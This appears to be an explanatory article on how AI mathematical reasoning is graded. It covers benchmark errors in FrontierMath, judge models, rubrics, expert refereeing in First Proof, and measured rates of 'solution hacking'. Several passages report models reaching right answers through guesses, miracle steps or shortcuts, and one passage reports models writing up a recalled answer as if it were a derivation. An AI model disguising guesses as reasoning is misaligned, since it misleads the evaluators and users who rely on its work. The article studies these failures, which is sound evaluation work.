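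The benchmark had changed in between. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 deletions, affecting 42% of the original 350 problems and leaving 338. The revision raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. So some of the apparent ceiling in 2025 may have come from faulty problems.

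Such errors are more likely in new and difficult problems, because few people have checked them. The sample about powers of 2 and 3 was public for four months before Matolcsi noticed that its statement made no sense as written. A wrong key does more harm in one respect when the answer is hard to guess, because a model that reasons correctly gets no credit and one that matches the key has probably repeated the author's mistake.

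Guessing cannot explain a score of 94%. Even if a model could guess the answers to a fifth of the problems it failed to solve, it would still have to answer 92.5% of all the problems by other means. But the score does not show whether the model derived, recalled or computed those answers, and the 2025 reviews describe much weaker models.

### What design cannot exclude

Epoch AI has since moved towards proofs. In September 2026 it announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems, stated in Lean, that were still open in August. A model must prove or disprove each statement, so it gets no credit for correctly guessing whether the statement is true. Epoch AI reports that people or models have since solved 17. But a model can find a formal proof by a long search through cases. Google's AlphaProof did something similar on a hard problem from the 2024 IMO, producing an accurate proof that Epoch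 AI called a low-level case-by-case analysis.

Another format requires the model to construct a mathematical object with certain properties, which a program then tests. The model cannot pass by giving an unsupported number, but it could still find the object by brute-force search. The format also limits the questions an evaluator can set. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a program can confirm that an object has the required properties but cannot verify a claim that no such object exists.

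Problem writers can guard only against the shortcuts they know about. One FrontierMath contributor believed that the formula behind his problem appeared nowhere in the literature, but a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

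## Grading the written derivation

Problem design cannot rule out every shortcut, so an evaluator who wants to rely on a model's reasoning has to read and grade the written derivation.

### Checking a solution step by step

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a problem about a moving point. Each move reflects the point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six moves the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver must find where it started. Two models gave the correct answer, which is also (−7, −1).

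One model worked backwards, undoing the last reflection to get (7, −1), the shift to get (7, −3) and the other reflection to get (7, 3). Together these three steps undo one move, but the model counted them as three moves. It repeated the three steps and gave (−7, −1) as the starting point, although it had undone only two of the six moves.

The other model used algebra. A move takes (*x*, *y*) to (−*x*, 2 − *y*), so two moves return any point to where it started, and six moves change nothing. The model then checked its answer by following the point forwards, and at one step wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

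Both solutions contain a mistake and both end in the right answer. A grader can work out how much each mistake matters as follows:

1. Split the solution into steps that each make one claim.
2. Check whether each claim follows from the problem and the earlier steps.
3. Start from the final answer and work backwards, marking every step it depends on.
4. Decide whether each mistake is fatal, repairable or irrelevant.

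In the algebraic solution, nothing depends on the final check, so the derivation is sound despite the slip there. In the backwards solution, the answer depends on the number of moves, which is wrong. If the problem had involved five moves, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of (7, 3). A reader could justify the answer by noticing that moves cancel in pairs, but that is the main idea of the problem and the solution doesn't contain it, so the mistake invalidates the derivation.

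Suppose a solver is asked for the positive number *x* that satisfies *x*² = 2*x*, and divides both sides by *x* without stating that *x* is not zero. This mistake is repairable, because the solver only needs to add that *x* is given as positive. If the task were to find every solution, dividing by *x* without considering zero would lose the solution *x* = 0.

Whether a mistake is repairable is often a matter of judgment. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, instructed its referees to treat an error as minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone having to review the correction (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

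A judge model can apply a similar scale. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored proofs from 0 to 10 according to how much repair they needed. Reviewers had pointed out a flaw in 17 of these proofs and described 13 as correct. A randomly chosen flawed proof had an 81% chance of getting a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one.

### Six types of false positive

Mang and colleagues also looked for patterns in models' false positives. They trained a small model with only an outcome check as its reward, then collected 680 of its solutions to 170 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types, and four annotators read the solutions and revised the list.

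| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Seeing that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and concluding that it always is | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Getting *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of *x* | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero, when in fact *x* = 2 | 34 |
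| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the triangle of largest area happens to be | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | Getting a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22 when the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct *x* = 1003 after some confused steps that do not lead to it | 21 |

One solution can contain several types of flaw. In a problem about finding a pair of functions, the model tried two pairs that failed, then gave the correct pair without deriving it. It tested this pair only for *n* = 1 but wrote that the pair worked for every *n*. It also made a calculation error that did not affect the answer.

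Some types of error are also more serious than others. Missing preconditions, the most common type, can often be fixed. Outcome irrelevance covers errors that the last step hides, such as writing −5 instead of 5, but Mang and colleagues also use it for harmless slips like the faulty check in the algebraic solution to the moving-point problem. Some of their false positives are therefore sound derivations with minor errors, so the counts overstate how much of the reasoning was worthless.

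To see whether stronger models have the same problem, Mang and colleagues made a challenge set of 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Annotators read one solution to each question from each of four models available in September 2025. They found false positives in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5 (14%), 8 of 27 by Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 by Claude Sonnet 4 (42%) and 12 of 25 by o4-mini (48%). The totals are below 32 presumably because they leave out wrong answers.

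These rates do not measure how often the models reason badly in general, because the questions are known to be ones where bad reasoning can produce a correct answer. The rate for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so short that the annotators sometimes struggled to assess them.

One of the questions asks how many pairs of positive numbers (*a*, *b*) satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab.$$

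Claude Sonnet 4 found a pair by trial, reported that some others failed, and concluded that there was only one. It was right, but trying a few pairs cannot exclude the rest. A sound solution could use the fact that the average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product. This gives

$$1+2a \ge 2\sqrt{2a}, \qquad 2+2b \ge 4\sqrt{b}, \qquad 2a+b \ge 2\sqrt{2ab}.$$

Multiplying the three inequalities shows that the left side of the equation is always at least 32*ab*. The two sides are equal only when equality holds in all three, which forces *a* = ½ and *b* = 1. A grader who checked only Claude Sonnet 4's statements about particular pairs might find nothing wrong, because the flaw is a missing argument.

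### How well judge models assess derivations

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judge models assess solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. In an initial annotation, people found that 16.98% of the models' solutions were false positives, which Wang and colleagues call lucky guesses. That percentage is of all solutions, so the share among those with right answers must be higher. In one example, a solver finds the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2π*r*. The answer, 4π, is right only because the radius is 2.

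The benchmark contains 2,530 solutions. Eighteen experts labelled whether each had the right final answer, and whether it also reached that answer by a sound derivation. The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with each label.

| Judge | Answer only | Answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 91.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 88.2% | 82.3% |
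| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 89.6% | 78.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, built to check answers | 88.7% | 73.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result for answer and derivation together, at 88.6%. Judges that generated a reasoning trace before their verdict usually did better, probably because finding a flaw requires following the argument.

These averages can hide poor detection of lucky guesses, the cases that matter most. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 81.6% for answer and derivation together but caught only 45.9% of the lucky guesses, and CompassVerifier-32B caught 4.7%.

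Wang and colleagues kept only hard cases, which affects all these figures. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge every candidate solution eight times and discarded those that got the same verdict each time. This removed many easy cases, so the judges would probably score higher on ordinary solutions. But it also removed any flawed solution that GPT-OSS-120B approved all eight times, and such solutions may well fool other judges too. GPT-OSS-120B's own scores are especially hard to interpret. The benchmark contains only solutions on which its verdicts varied, so it is not surprising that it caught about half of the lucky guesses. The benchmark is better for comparing the other judges with one another than for estimating how often they will be wrong.

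### Why a correct answer misleads graders

Judges find it harder to spot bad reasoning when the answer is right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) made this the main question of *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct solutions to school and competition problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the answer. They deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, removed from the problem a fact that the solution relied on, or had a model write a circular argument. Judges marked each solution from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counted as noticing the damage.

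All nine models in the study could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, and they detected at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the flawed solutions that ended in a right answer, OpenAI's o1 detected 25.2%, GPT-5 detected 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, detected 83.4%.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and the solver must find the number of trucks. In the circular solution, the student claims that a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" requires the number to be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave this full marks and, in its explanation, credited the student with reasoning equivalent to *t* + 2*t* = 60, which the student never wrote.

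Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. This checks the answer well but can distract them from the derivation. Ren and colleagues withheld the answer key from their judge, but that doesn't remove this bias, because a strong model can work out the answer itself.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a correct final answer was causing models to approve flawed solutions. They took damaged solutions that four open models had approved and added 1 to the final number, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models' verdicts changed in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. They also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at the answer with those from the version with the wrong number, which changed 52.2% to 85.6% of verdicts. The models should have rejected these solutions before the number changed, although a wrong final number is also a good reason to reject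 a solution.

People did better than most of the models. A group of 195 American adults noticed 74.5% of the damaged solutions and solved 80.8% of the problems, but they saw only grade-school problems, while the models also had harder ones. People did little better than chance on solutions with a deleted step, which were also difficult for every model. The models had instructions to mark such solutions down, but some of these cases are debatable, because a grader who can easily supply the missing step might reasonably call it a repairable gap.

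*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) found a smaller effect. Gemini 3 Flash checked 400 model-written solutions to competition problems, all containing a reasoning error. It detected 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when the answer was right.

They also studied schoolchildren's explanations from a teaching platform. Asked for (−8) − (−5), some children wrote that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the negatives make it −3. The answer is right, but the same rule gives the wrong answer to (−5) − (−8). Gemini 3 Flash detected the misconception in 51 of the 61 cases where a child had one but answered correctly, and it wrongly reported a misconception in 6% of sound explanations.

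Even a 6% error rate is a serious problem when flawed reasoning is rare. Suppose that 16 of 1,000 correct answers rest on a misconception. The model would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 59 of the other 984. Imran and Bulathwela likewise estimate about four false alarms for each real detection. Such a model can help a teacher decide which explanations to read, but it should not deduct marks on its own.

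### Expert grading in First Proof

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), an early example, experts graded language models' full solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. First Proof set harder problems. Its second round, in June 2026, had ten research problems, which need specialist graders. The contributor of each problem had a proof of at most eight pages that had not been made public.

Four AI systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, graded them at a two-day meeting at Harvard without knowing which system had written each one. Each solution had at least two referees, and editors used the referees' reports to give it one of four verdicts.

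| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that may not be salvageable | 19 |

The two highest verdicts counted as passes. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, and the best system, ProofCouncil, had passing solutions to six.

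The referees gave most weight to correctness. The organisers told them that a correct and comprehensible proof should receive a verdict of minor revisions or better, even if its writing or citations were poor. Three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands passed even though they closely followed an earlier paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, without properly crediting him. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, journal referees would probably have rejected one of them immediately for this.

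The reports suggest that a grader should check the hardest step first. Many solutions covered routine parts in great detail but justified the hardest step only by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. One solution deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement the system had to prove, and Guth's paper contains no such result.

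Specialists sometimes disagreed about whether an error could be fixed. In a problem about matroids, abstract structures that generalise linear independence, one solution relied on a "fact" wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected, and the editors rejected it.

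Running each system on the whole set cost between $117 and $4,799. Abouzaid and colleagues do not give the cost of grading, but they say each referee received modest research funding. Thirty people working for two days is 60 working days, or about a day and a half per solution. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

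The scoring in First Proof's third round, in October 2026, took into account the work of reading wrong proofs. An incorrect solution could lose marks, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine does not measure its progress, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

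### Comparing experts, rubrics and step-level scorers

Few evaluators can bring 30 specialists together for two days. One cheaper option is a judge model with a rubric that lists what a solution to a particular problem must establish and how many marks each part is worth. Another is a step-level scorer, a model trained to mark each step separately.

Mang and colleagues compared their rubric-based judge with an existing step-level scorer on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed flaws against false alarms. The judge scored 0.69 and the scorer 0.38. A model of similar size to the judge that was given only the list of six error types scored 0.55. The rubric-based judge had an advantage, because they had trained it on marks from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of learning from Gemini.

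| Grader | Cost | Agreement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | About a day and a half per research-level solution in First Proof | Mostly the same or neighbouring verdicts in First Proof | Differing over whether a gap is repairable |
| Judge model with a rubric | One call to a strong model to write each rubric, then one pass per solution | F1 of 0.69 with human labels | Passing a flawed solution that appears to meet every criterion |
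| Step-level scorer | Cheap to run, but training may need hundreds of thousands of step labels | F1 of 0.38 with human labels | Giving high marks to steps that look plausible, and so missing the flaw |

Of the solutions that the rubric-based judge scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were still false positives, compared with 98.2% of those it scored 0. Sun and colleagues also tried step-level scorers on their damaged solutions. Training is meant to make these scorers check every step, but they failed in similar ways to other judges.

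Judge models can also be too strict. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check solutions on a large scale, and compared its verdicts with people's. It flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that people considered unsound, but also 93 of the 555 that they considered sound. Nearly a quarter of the solutions it flagged were therefore flagged wrongly, although Mang and colleagues write that it makes very few spurious accusations. On university-level proofs, however, *QEDBench* (2026) found that judge models gave higher marks than experts did.

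Making a judge stricter may only trade false positives for false negatives. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes an AI-assisted pipeline for grading number theory proofs. On proofs in ordinary language, the pipeline reduced false positives from 7.1% to 4.9%, but it also rejected more correct proofs, and overall agreement did not improve.

Whether it is worse for a judge to accept a flawed proof or reject a sound one depends on the purpose. Someone searching for new proofs may tolerate a judge that rejects many sound ones, as long as the proofs it accepts are sound. In *QED* (2026), a judge model accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts then accepted all 17. That result is good for a search but would not be enough for a benchmark score, since any sound proofs among the other 197 would count as failures.

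### When a valid solution differs from the reference

A reference solution can help a judge notice what is missing. Imran and Bulathwela report that, in preliminary experiments, giving models a mark scheme seemed to improve their detection of misconceptions. But a judge may then treat any difference from the reference as an error. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a judge model compared AI-written proofs with longer human ones. The judge marked three of the AI proofs incomplete because they left out a case about cubes that the human proof included. Two experts found that the statement did not require this case and that the three proofs were correct.

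Mang and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling the model that wrote their rubrics not to favour any method. Their example is a proof that the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) form a square. A solver can show that the four sides are equal and one angle is a right angle, or that the diagonals are equal, perpendicular and bisect each other. The rubric gives full marks for any set of properties that proves the shape is a square, but not for four equal sides alone, since a rhombus has those too.

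Writing a rubric that covers every method is hard. For example, one can also prove that the figure is a square by rotating it 90° about (2, 2). Each corner moves to the next, so all the sides must be equal and all the angles must be right angles. The example rubric requires calculations of properties such as lengths and slopes, so a judge that applied it literally could give this proof very few marks. Mang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in training, where a fixed scorer might undervalue valid new reasoning as the model improves.

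Experts can recognize a sound argument even when it differs from the reference solution. In First Proof, one system solved a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation by a different route from the contributors' and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless. Another problem asked for a description of what certain coefficients count. Three systems gave three different descriptions, none of them the one in the human solution. All three passed, but a rubric requiring the contributors' description would have failed them.

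An evaluator who cannot afford experts can test a rubric on a few sound solutions that use different methods, and rewrite any criterion on which one of them loses marks. The judge should also have to identify, for each mark it deducts, the false step in the solution or the part of the problem left unproved. The complaint about the missing case of cubes would not meet this requirement, because the problem never asked for that case.

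## Telling a shortcut from a valid unusual method

A solution can be correct at every step and still not use the ability that the problem's author wanted to test. The AIME problem about triples of cubes asks for the last three digits of the count, which are 735. A Python script that counts the triples uses no number theory, but its answer is certain because it checks every case.

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) reproduces a solution in which a small language model also got 735. The model wrote that *x* and *x*³ always leave the same remainder when divided by 27, which is false for *x* = 2. It then counted the wrong triples, added 27 remainders as if they were evenly spaced, and calculated 27 × 545 as 14,735 instead of 14,715. Without this last error, it would have answered 715.

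Deng used two judge models and some manual review to check 239 correct AIME answers from small models, and found that 231 (96.7%) depended on a flaw. The problems were unusually hard for these models, since each was solved by some models and never by others. Each model also had 4,096 attempts per problem. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would produce about four correct answers in that many attempts.

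Neither the script nor the false claim about remainders shows any skill in number theory, but only the script establishes the answer. A *shortcut* reaches the correct answer without using the ability the problem is meant to test. A *valid alternative method* is sound but differs from the reference solution or from what people usually do. The script is a shortcut if the evaluator wants to test number theory, and a valid alternative method if the evaluator wants to test the ability to get such counts right.

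### Three questions about a solution

Ren and colleagues define *solution hacking* as follows. Each problem has an ability *C* that it should test, and a set *M* of methods that experts accept as legitimate ways of using that ability. *M* may contain methods that the reference solution doesn't use. A solution is a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it substitutes a shortcut from outside *M* for the ability *C*. They turn this into three questions:

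1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem should test? Guessing some incidental value does not count.
2. Does the method bypass the ability, or does it use the ability in a different way from the reference solution?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Two of their chemistry cases illustrate these questions. In one, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% thallium, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have excluded both. A solver could instead start from the 81% figure. A thallium atom has a mass of about 204 units, so the rest of the salt must have a mass of about 48 units per thallium atom. Sulfate fits because its 96 units are shared between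 two thallium atoms. Carbonate and nitrate don't fit because they have 30 and 62 units per thallium atom.

In the other case, the model used the data to derive an equation relating two unknown masses before trying iron. It checked every condition in the problem and used the same equation to exclude other metals. The first model also tested a candidate but did not rule out the alternatives.

A wrong candidate can fit the data almost as well as the right one. Another problem gave a metal content of 40.0%, and the model went through salts it remembered until one matched. Calcium carbonate is 40.0% calcium, but copper sulfate is 39.8% copper and table salt is 39.3% sodium, so a solver who accepts the first near match could easily name the wrong compound.

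Ren and colleagues also give weight to whether a model started from the data or from a candidate answer. This seems less important. If the first model had started with thallium sulfate and then excluded every other salt, its answer would have been just as well supported.

### One technique in two roles

A grader can use the questions to judge a technique by what it does in a particular solution. Ren and colleagues describe five techniques that are legitimate in some solutions and not in others, and the table gives a simple example of each.

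| Technique | Legitimate use | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Trying candidates | Finding that 2 and 3 solve $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, which cannot have a third solution | Finding that 2 and 4 solve $x^2 = 2^x$, and assuming that no other positive number does |
| Quoting a formula | Using *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* inside a longer problem | Using it when the task is to derive it |
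| Checking cases | Checking that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 3 for one number with each possible remainder on division by 3 | Checking *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and assuming that the pattern continues |
| Computing numerically | Substituting a derived solution into the equation to check it | Homing in on a solution by repeated trials when the task is to derive it exactly |
| Simplifying | Ignoring air resistance when the problem allows it | Ignoring it when the problem gives a drag coefficient, and landing within the 5% that the answer check tolerates |

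The two entries for *n*³ − *n* can involve exactly the same calculations. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 leave the remainders 1, 2 and 0 on division by 3, which are the only possible ones. To turn these three examples into a proof, the solver has to point out that only the remainder matters.

The first row shows that a method can fit the definition of solution hacking, because it bypasses the expected ability, and still establish the answer. Ren and colleagues introduce the term with a model that tries numbers in a quadratic equation until it finds the roots, when the setter expected it to use the quadratic formula. If the model finds two different roots and confirms both exactly, it has solved the equation completely.

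Answers from memory can be difficult to classify too. One physics problem asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope that would shrink to nothing if no force stretched it. The model got stuck, wrote that it remembered the shape as a parabola, and added two lines of justification. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut, but a proper derivation is hardly longer. Label each point of the rope by the fraction *u* of the rope's mass that lies to its left. The tension is proportional to the rate at which position changes with *u*, and the change in tension along the rope must balance the weight. For the horizontal position *x* and the height *y*, this gives

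$$x''(u) = 0, \qquad y''(u) = \text{a constant},$$

so *y* is a quadratic function of *x*, which is a parabola. A grader therefore has to read the two lines and see whether they contain this argument. If they do, it makes no difference to the proof that the model remembered the answer first.

### The six consecutive primes

In one problem, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number *N*. The model reasoned that consecutive primes of this size are close together, so all six must be near the sixth root of *N*, about 200,162.3. It tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, then multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until a product equaled *N*.

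The same method finds the three consecutive primes whose product is 1,001. The cube root of 1,001 is just over 10, and the nearest primes are 5, 7, 11 and 13. 5 × 7 × 11 is 385, which is too small, but 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001.

According to Ren and colleagues, the solution to the six-prime problem fails on all three questions because the search replaces the central step, does not use the number-theoretic ability the problem is meant to test, and checks only that the candidate matches the given product.

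They are mistaken on the third question. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, so if six primes multiply to *N*, no other set of primes does. Matching the product is therefore enough to establish the answer, unlike matching a metal content of 81%, which other salts might share. The model must still multiply the primes exactly, which a grader can check in seconds with a computer.

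The first two questions depend on what the setter wanted, and Ren and colleagues do not say which derivation they expected. The search makes good use of the fact that the primes are consecutive. Dividing *N* by each prime in turn would ignore that fact and take about 18,000 divisions to reach the first factor. A setter who wanted to test a general factoring method would have had no reason to mention that fact.

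Other problem setters have wanted this kind of search. *My Soltuion for Problem C*, by the contestant chinmayajha (2021), describes a problem from Google's 2021 coding contest Kick Start in which the solver must find the largest number up to a given limit that is the product of two consecutive primes. The official solution relies on the small gaps between primes, and *Google Kick Start 2021 Round B Tutorial* calls it "a very beautiful brute-force solution". A puzzle in Flying Colours Maths' *Ask Uncle Colin* is to find six consecutive even numbers whose product is 3,870,720. The blog's first method estimates the sixth root of the product, which leads to the even numbers from 8 to 18, and its second uses factorisation.

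The model's solution is better described as a valid alternative method. It would still be poor evidence that the model can factor large numbers in general, because the estimate is useless if the six primes have very different sizes. An evaluator who wants to claim this general ability should test the model on a number whose prime factors vary that much.

If evaluators call both the prime search and the thallium guess "hacks", they obscure the fact that only the search proves its answer. They can avoid this by recording two verdicts for each solution, one on whether the reasoning establishes the answer and one on whether it uses the ability they want to measure. Someone who needs the six primes can then ignore the second verdict.

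Disputed searches make up a fairly small part of the results that follow. Of the 405 mathematics solutions that Ren and colleagues' judge classed as shortcuts, 44.0% guessed a formula, 24.7% guessed the answer, 9.1% used numerical search and 7.2% used enumeration. These shares are rough, because the experts agreed with an earlier version of the judge on the category of only 48% of the solutions that both considered shortcuts.

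### How often models take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to medium and hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The medium problems came mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and the hard ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Some medium problems came from IMO-Bench, which also has 60 proof problems on which models get credit only for correct reasoning (*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025).

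To build a judge that detects shortcuts, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions as shortcuts or clean, with one expert per solution. They used 180 of these labels to refine the judge's instructions and kept the other 120 for testing. The final judge is a panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it flags a solution when at least two models classify it as a shortcut. No model judges its own solutions, so those are flagged only when both other models classify them as shortcuts.

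The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the 293 usable labels. This is a modest result, since a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on 64.8%. The task is hard partly because the panel has no list of acceptable methods and must work out which ability the setter meant to test. Its instructions describe the expected solution as "a principled derivation, the way a domain expert would", so the panel may mark a sound method as a shortcut if no expert would think of it.

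The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to a separate set of easy problems, 28.3% on the medium problems and 37.4% on the hard ones. Part of this rise comes from the choice of models, because only leading models attempted the easy problems, while the medium and hard figures include weaker models such as GPT-4.1. For the strongest current version in each model family, the rate still rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 16.1% on medium and 26.3% on hard ones.

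These rates also include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition requires a right one. The panel flagged about 60 of every 100 of GPT-4.1's solutions, but only about four of those 60 had the right answer. The rise therefore measures how much more often models try shortcuts on harder problems. The share of correct answers that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

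Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate. Although PHYBench's physics problems are difficult, its rate was 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because PHYBench's answers are formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers, but they did not test this directly.

The shortcut label makes sense only for problems meant to test a derivation. In a trial on general-knowledge questions, which test memory, an early version of the judge flagged 75.5% of answers for relying on memory.

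Checking for false steps gives different verdicts from checking for shortcuts. Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on correct answers from 109 shortcut solutions and 117 clean ones. It found no error in 14.7% of the shortcut solutions and flagged 53.0% of the clean ones for minor slips. A step checker can miss a shortcut such as a numerical search because the search may contain no errors. But the checker found errors in the other 85% of shortcut solutions, which suggests that shortcuts and faulty reasoning often occur together.

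### Adjusting accuracy for shortcuts

Ren and colleagues propose a second score, *derivation-adjusted accuracy*, which gives credit only for answers that are correct and clean. For solution *i*, let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let *H*ᵢ be 1 if the judge flags the solution and 0 if not. The adjusted accuracy is the average of

$$C_i(1 - H_i)$$

over all the solutions. The table gives both scores for five of the eleven models.

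| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers flagged | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment changes the order at the top. Out of 1,000 problems, GPT-5.5 would get 481 right and Kimi-K3 469. The panel would flag about 101 of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 52 of Kimi-K3's, leaving GPT-5.5 with 380 and Kimi-K3 with 417.

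Most of Kimi-K3's lead over GPT-5.5 could disappear if missing responses were counted as wrong. Kimi-K3 gave no response to 7.2% of the problems. If its scores exclude these problems, counting them as wrong would lower its adjusted accuracy from 41.7% to about 38.7%, less than a point above GPT-5.5. The same correction would lower DeepSeek-V4-Pro's adjusted accuracy from 34.8% to about 26.9%, because it gave no response to 22.7% of the problems.

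Gemini 3.1 Pro is on the judging panel and doesn't grade its own solutions, so the other two judges must both agree to flag one. For GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, two votes out of three are enough. The difference makes score comparisons between panel members and other models less fair.

The judge may also respond to how openly a model admits to guessing. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before trying a candidate, which is easy to flag. Experts found that the judge often missed shortcuts when the model recalled an answer and then wrote up the check as if it were an analysis. So two models that guess equally often could get different adjusted scores because of how they write.

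### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged clean solutions. In the expert-labelled sample, it caught 63 of 103 shortcuts (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%). Some misses were due to unchecked arithmetic. For example, an earlier version of the judge accepted one model's false claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number equal to 23² × 1,867 to be prime.

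Whether the misses outnumber the false flags depends on how common shortcuts are. If a share *t* of solutions are shortcuts and the error rates stay the same, the panel flags a share

$$f = 0.61t + 0.17(1 - t).$$

The share of solutions the panel flags equals the true share of shortcuts, *t*, when *t* is about 30%. The panel undercounts shortcuts above that rate and overcounts them below it. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were shortcuts, the panel would flag 61 of them and 153 clean solutions, for a total of 214. On this calculation, the 37.4% flagged on hard problems would mean a true rate of about 46%, and the 28.3% flagged on medium problems would mean about 26%.

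The error rates do not stay the same, however. With a 17% rate of false flags, the panel would have flagged about 100 of the 603 solutions to easy problems even if none were shortcuts, but it flagged only about 13. On the harder problems it flagged only 12.3% of Kimi-K3's solutions, so its rate of false flags there must also have been below 17%.

Some of the difference probably arises because Ren and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged in their sample of 300. The clean solutions therefore looked unusually suspicious, and the shortcuts were unusually easy to spot, so the panel may catch fewer than 61% of shortcuts elsewhere. Both effects support the claim that the published rates are too low.

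Ren and colleagues also made a separate estimate with the earlier judge. Overall, experts confirmed 62.6% of its flags and found shortcuts in 20.7% of the solutions it had passed, but both proportions varied between subjects. Correcting the rates separately for each subject and each of the three models in the sample raised the estimated shortcut rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from about 13% to 22% in physics and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry. This correction is reasonable for the models and problems that supplied the sample, but it would not work for very different ones, because it gives a rate of about 14% in mathematics, 17% in physics and 30% in chemistry even when the judge flags nothing.

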